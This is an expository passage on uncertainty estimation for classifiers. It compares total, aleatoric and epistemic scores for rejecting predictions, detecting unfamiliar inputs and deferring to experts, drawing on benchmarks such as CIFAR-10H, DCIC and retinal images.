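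Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, apply the same split to the members of an ensemble:

$$\underbrace{1 - \max_c \bar p_c}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big(1 - \max_c p_{m,c}\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big(\max_c p_{m,c} - p_{m,\hat y}\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

If two ensemble members output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6), their average is (0.65, 0.35). The total uncertainty is 0.35, of which 0.25 is aleatoric and 0.10 is epistemic. This total is one minus the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of the averaged prediction, so that simple score already includes the epistemic uncertainty relevant to errors, as far as the ensemble can capture it.

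Hofman and colleagues prove that a system should reject predictions in order of total uncertainty, measured with the same loss that rejection is meant to reduce. When that loss counts errors, this agrees with Chow's rule. They call it "somewhat questionable" to judge epistemic scores by rejection performance, since those scores are not suited to rejection. They also warn that the result assumes a reasonably accurate second-order distribution. If all ensemble members make the same confident mistake, total uncertainty is too low as well.

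### Limiting both errors and regret

A system can also aim to abstain only where its training data are insufficient. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) formalises this goal by penalising regret instead of loss. The best rule then abstains when the expected regret exceeds a fixed cost.

They illustrate this with a straight line fitted to ten noisy points, most of them near $x = 0$. The noise there has a variance of 2.66, so a rule that abstains when total uncertainty exceeds 2 gives no answer in the middle of the training data. The epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the line itself, is about a tenth of the noise there, so a rule that abstains when epistemic uncertainty exceeds 1 does give an answer.

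Paplhám and colleagues treat the two goals as ends of one family. They ask which rule accepts the most inputs while keeping both the average loss and the average regret of the accepted predictions within set limits. If $A(x)$ is the true aleatoric uncertainty and $E(x)$ the true regret, the best rule accepts an input when

$$(1-\lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\,E(x) \le \tau, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \le \lambda \le 1.$$

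The proof puts a price on each limit, say $a$ for loss and $b$ for regret. Accepting an input gains one unit of coverage and uses up $a(A+E)$ of the loss allowance and $bE$ of the regret allowance. Accepting is worthwhile when

$$a\,A + (a+b)\,E < 1.$$

Dividing by $2a+b$ makes the weights add up to 1 and gives $\lambda = (a+b)/(2a+b)$. Regret counts towards both limits, so it never gets less weight than aleatoric uncertainty.

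Ordinary error detection is the case where only the loss matters, so $b$ is zero and the weights are equal. If only the regret matters, $a$ is zero and all the weight falls on the epistemic part. In the example of the two photographs, a detector with equal weights rejects the ambiguous image before the correctly labelled cat, and the order switches once $\lambda$ passes 0.54.

The theorem concerns the true quantities, which are not available to any deployed system. It also assumes that ties are negligible. When the loss only counts errors, many inputs have exactly zero regret, and the best rule may have to accept some tied inputs at random.

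### The best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection has a different ideal score. If $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is the density of familiar inputs and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ that of unfamiliar ones, the best score is the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score detects more unfamiliar inputs than the ratio at the same false-alarm rate. The ratio does not use the labels or the classifier's predictions, and unlike the regret, it does not shrink as the training set grows.

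Paplhám and colleagues compute the ideal scores exactly on an artificial curve. One stretch oscillates quickly with little noise, another has few training points, and a third is very noisy. For each score, they reject the 20 percent of inputs ranked highest. Ranking by expected loss mostly rejects the noisy stretch, ranking by regret rejects places where the fitted curve is wrong, and ranking by the density ratio rejects the stretch with few data. The overlap of two rejected sets divided by their union is 0.26 for loss and regret, and at most 0.01 for loss and the density ratio.

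Real scores show a similar specialisation. Hofman and colleagues trained an ensemble on CIFAR-10 and tested it with CIFAR-100 images as the unfamiliar inputs. Mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.762 for the error-based epistemic score. The error-based score is zero whenever all members predict the same class, even if their confidence differs.

### Fourteen methods on images with repeated labels

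Measuring regret on real images requires the true class probabilities, which Paplhám and colleagues approximate with repeated human labels. CIFAR-10H supplies about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If 45 people answer "cat" and five answer "dog", the reference probabilities are 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog. The researchers also use DCIC, a group of eight smaller image collections, and APPA-REAL, a set of faces with several people's guesses of each face's age.

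They ranked fourteen methods by how well each one's epistemic estimate performed on regret, selective prediction and OOD detection, using the same networks for each task. The table gives the correlations between these rankings on CIFAR-10H. Near OOD inputs are CIFAR-100 photographs, and far ones include handwritten digits and textures.

| Rankings compared | Log loss | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.95 |
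| Regret and near OOD detection | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Regret and far OOD detection | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Selective prediction and near OOD detection | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Selective prediction and far OOD detection | 0.12 | 0.16 |

With only fourteen methods, a correlation below 0.53 could easily be due to chance. But the regret rankings are stable, with a correlation of 0.93 between training seeds under log loss. A method's success at detecting unfamiliar images is therefore a poor guide to how well it finds errors or regret.

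The 0.96 mostly reflects the data, so it is not strong evidence that error detection needs epistemic uncertainty. Under log loss, regret made up 69 percent of the typical network's expected loss on CIFAR-10H. The true loss and the true regret had a rank correlation of 0.99, so any score that ranked one well would also rank the other well.

Methods can rank differently on regret and selective prediction when the networks learn the ambiguity better. Training on all the human answers for each image instead of a single label lowered the median share of regret on the DCIC datasets from 59 to 37 percent. With this training, the method rankings for regret and selective prediction correlated at only 0.25 on one of the datasets, Treeversity#6, although the regret rankings from two seeds still correlated at 0.82.

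A more direct test compares each method's epistemic and total estimates on the same predictions. These are the normalised areas for errors and for regret on CIFAR-10H, both measured with zero-one loss. An ideal ordering scores 0 and a random one scores 1.

| Method | Errors, epistemic score | Errors, total score | Regret, epistemic score | Regret, total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.616 | 0.275 | 0.347 | 0.066 |
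| Dropout, rate 0.5 | 0.820 | 0.325 | 0.726 | 0.115 |
| Laplace, last layer | 0.981 | 0.315 | 0.969 | 0.103 |
| SWAG | 0.291 | 0.194 | 0.173 | 0.113 |
| Evidential network | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.093 | 0.092 |
| DDU | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.089 | 0.089 |

For all fourteen methods, the total score ranked both errors and regret at least as well as the epistemic score did, even though a good epistemic estimate should be better at ranking regret. Part of the gap probably comes from ties, since this epistemic score is zero wherever the sampled predictions agree on the label. With log loss, the epistemic score is mutual information, which has fewer ties, and the gap is much smaller. For the deep ensemble, the area for regret is 0.478 with mutual information and 0.450 with predictive entropy.

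The evidential network's good scores measure only how well it ranks its own predictions. Its accuracy was 90.3 percent, compared with 95.9 percent for the ensemble, and its area for log-loss regret before normalisation was the largest of the fourteen methods.

### The Pareto gap

The theorem suggests that having two estimates is useful, because a weighted sum of them could serve any trade-off between loss and regret. Paplhám and colleagues use the Pareto gap to measure how close a method comes to doing this. They first use the true quantities to find the best attainable combinations of coverage, loss and regret. For each one, they find the closest combination the method can reach by varying the weights on its two estimates, where distance counts only the measures on which the method does worse. The gap is the average of these distances divided by the average for a random ordering, so 0 is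 optimal and 1 is no better than chance.

Combining the estimates helped little. Under log loss on CIFAR-10H, the best weighted sum had a median gap across methods only 6 percent smaller than that of the best single estimate, even though the researchers chose the weights on the test images, which favours the combination.

On CIFAR-10H there was little to gain. The ideal score can also be written as

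$$(1-\lambda)\,T(x) + (2\lambda-1)\,E(x), \qquad T = A + E,$$

and neither weight is ever negative. If $T$ and $E$ rank the inputs in the same order, every such mixture gives that order too, and a single score is enough.

That explanation fails for Treeversity#6 and another DCIC dataset, Pig, where the true loss and regret clearly differ. Combining the estimates reduced the median gap by only 9 percent on Treeversity#6, to 0.28, and 4 percent on Pig, to 0.40. The problem is the estimates themselves, which are usually correlated and both far from the true values, so no weighting of them recovers the missing information. A few methods did better. BatchEnsemble's gap on Treeversity#6, for example, fell by 22 percent.

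### When errors come mainly from unfamiliar inputs

If nearly all inputs are clear and the errors come from gaps in the training data, aleatoric uncertainty is close to zero, so total uncertainty is almost entirely epistemic. The malignant lesions at the new hospital may be an example. In such cases, a perfect epistemic score would be an excellent failure detector, and a softmax output that misses epistemic uncertainty would estimate total uncertainty poorly.

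Current estimates do not clearly deliver this benefit. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, tested a five-member ensemble on a mixture of 80 percent CIFAR-10 photographs and 20 percent house numbers. Rejecting images by mutual information gave the worst results, behind both the aleatoric estimate and MSP.

Their explanation is that all these scores describe uncertainty about the label and none measures whether the input belongs to the domain. They also note that the mutual information of $M$ equally weighted members cannot exceed $\log_2 M$, or 2.32 bits for five, however strange the input is. That limit is probably not the main problem, because mutual information averaged only 0.28 on the house numbers in the experiments by Zamyatin and colleagues. Errors that all members share are a more serious problem.

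Aldomà and colleagues propose a third component, domain uncertainty, based on the density of the input given the training data $D$. Together with the prediction it forms the joint distribution

$$p(x, y \mid D) = p(x \mid D)\; p(y \mid x, D).$$

As a confidence score, the product of MSP and input density would rank an image with an MSP of 0.95 and a tenth of the typical density below an image of typical density with an MSP of 0.5. Computed with the true input density, the joint score rejected errors substantially better than MSP alone.

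A real system does not have that density. Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge that learned density models for images are unreliable and sometimes assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. The test also favors the method because it counts every house number as an error. In ordinary use, a low density would also flag rare inputs that are easy to classify. The result supports adding information about the input where unknown classes are common, but it does not show that mutual information provides it.

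### When the response depends on the cause

The best argument for a separate epistemic score applies when the system sends the inputs it abstains on to an expert. Suppose the expert sees the same image and always gives the most probable label. Deferring an input then lowers its chance of error from $A + E$ to $A$, so the benefit is exactly the regret, $E$. In the example of 100 images, the expert would correct the 10 mislabelled clear ones but would still be wrong on half of the 20 ambiguous ones. If expert time is scarce and the aim is to reduce final errors, regret is the better guide to which inputs to defer.

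That changes if the abstention leads to a biopsy or a second photograph, which can also resolve ambiguity. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents that operate computers or robots. An agent's choice to act, look again or ask for help should depend on whether more information would resolve the uncertainty, how hard that information would be to get, and how easily the agent could undo a mistake.

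*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers agents that can pay a language model for advice. The value of asking depends on whether the answer could change the decision. Advice cannot help when the outcome is very noisy but every plausible model recommends the same action. An entirely new situation may also have an obvious best action, so epistemic uncertainty alone is not enough to decide whether to ask.

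Sometimes the relevant question is which class the model is ignorant about. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, split mutual information into an approximate contribution from each class,

$$C_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{2\mu_k},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ are the mean and variance of that class's probability across the sampled predictions. The same variance counts ten times as much for a class with an average probability of 0.05 as for one with 0.5, so disagreement about a rare, dangerous class stays visible.

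They tested this on photographs of the retina, where missing a severe stage of diabetic eye disease is much worse than a false alarm. They measured risk as the share of accepted severe cases that the network labelled as safe, averaged over coverage. Scores for the severe classes lowered this risk by 34.7 percent compared with mutual information and by 56.2 percent compared with variance. Both comparisons are between epistemic scores, so they do not show an advantage over softmax probabilities. Some of the gain may come from targeting the more harmful error, and the averaged probability of a severe class could also be used for that.

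Collecting more training data is the response most closely associated with epistemic uncertainty, but high regret does not reliably indicate which images to label. Paplhám and colleagues selected images by their true regret on seven DCIC datasets. With one label per image, this produced less accurate retrained networks than random selection did on six of the seven. Selecting by ordinary scores from the same network, such as entropy, worked better than selecting by true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons across both kinds of labels. On APPA-REAL, however, selecting by true regret worked better than random selection for all fourteen methods when each selected face came with the full set of age guesses. A label is valuable if it improves predictions on many other inputs, whereas regret measures only how much the current model could improve on that one image.
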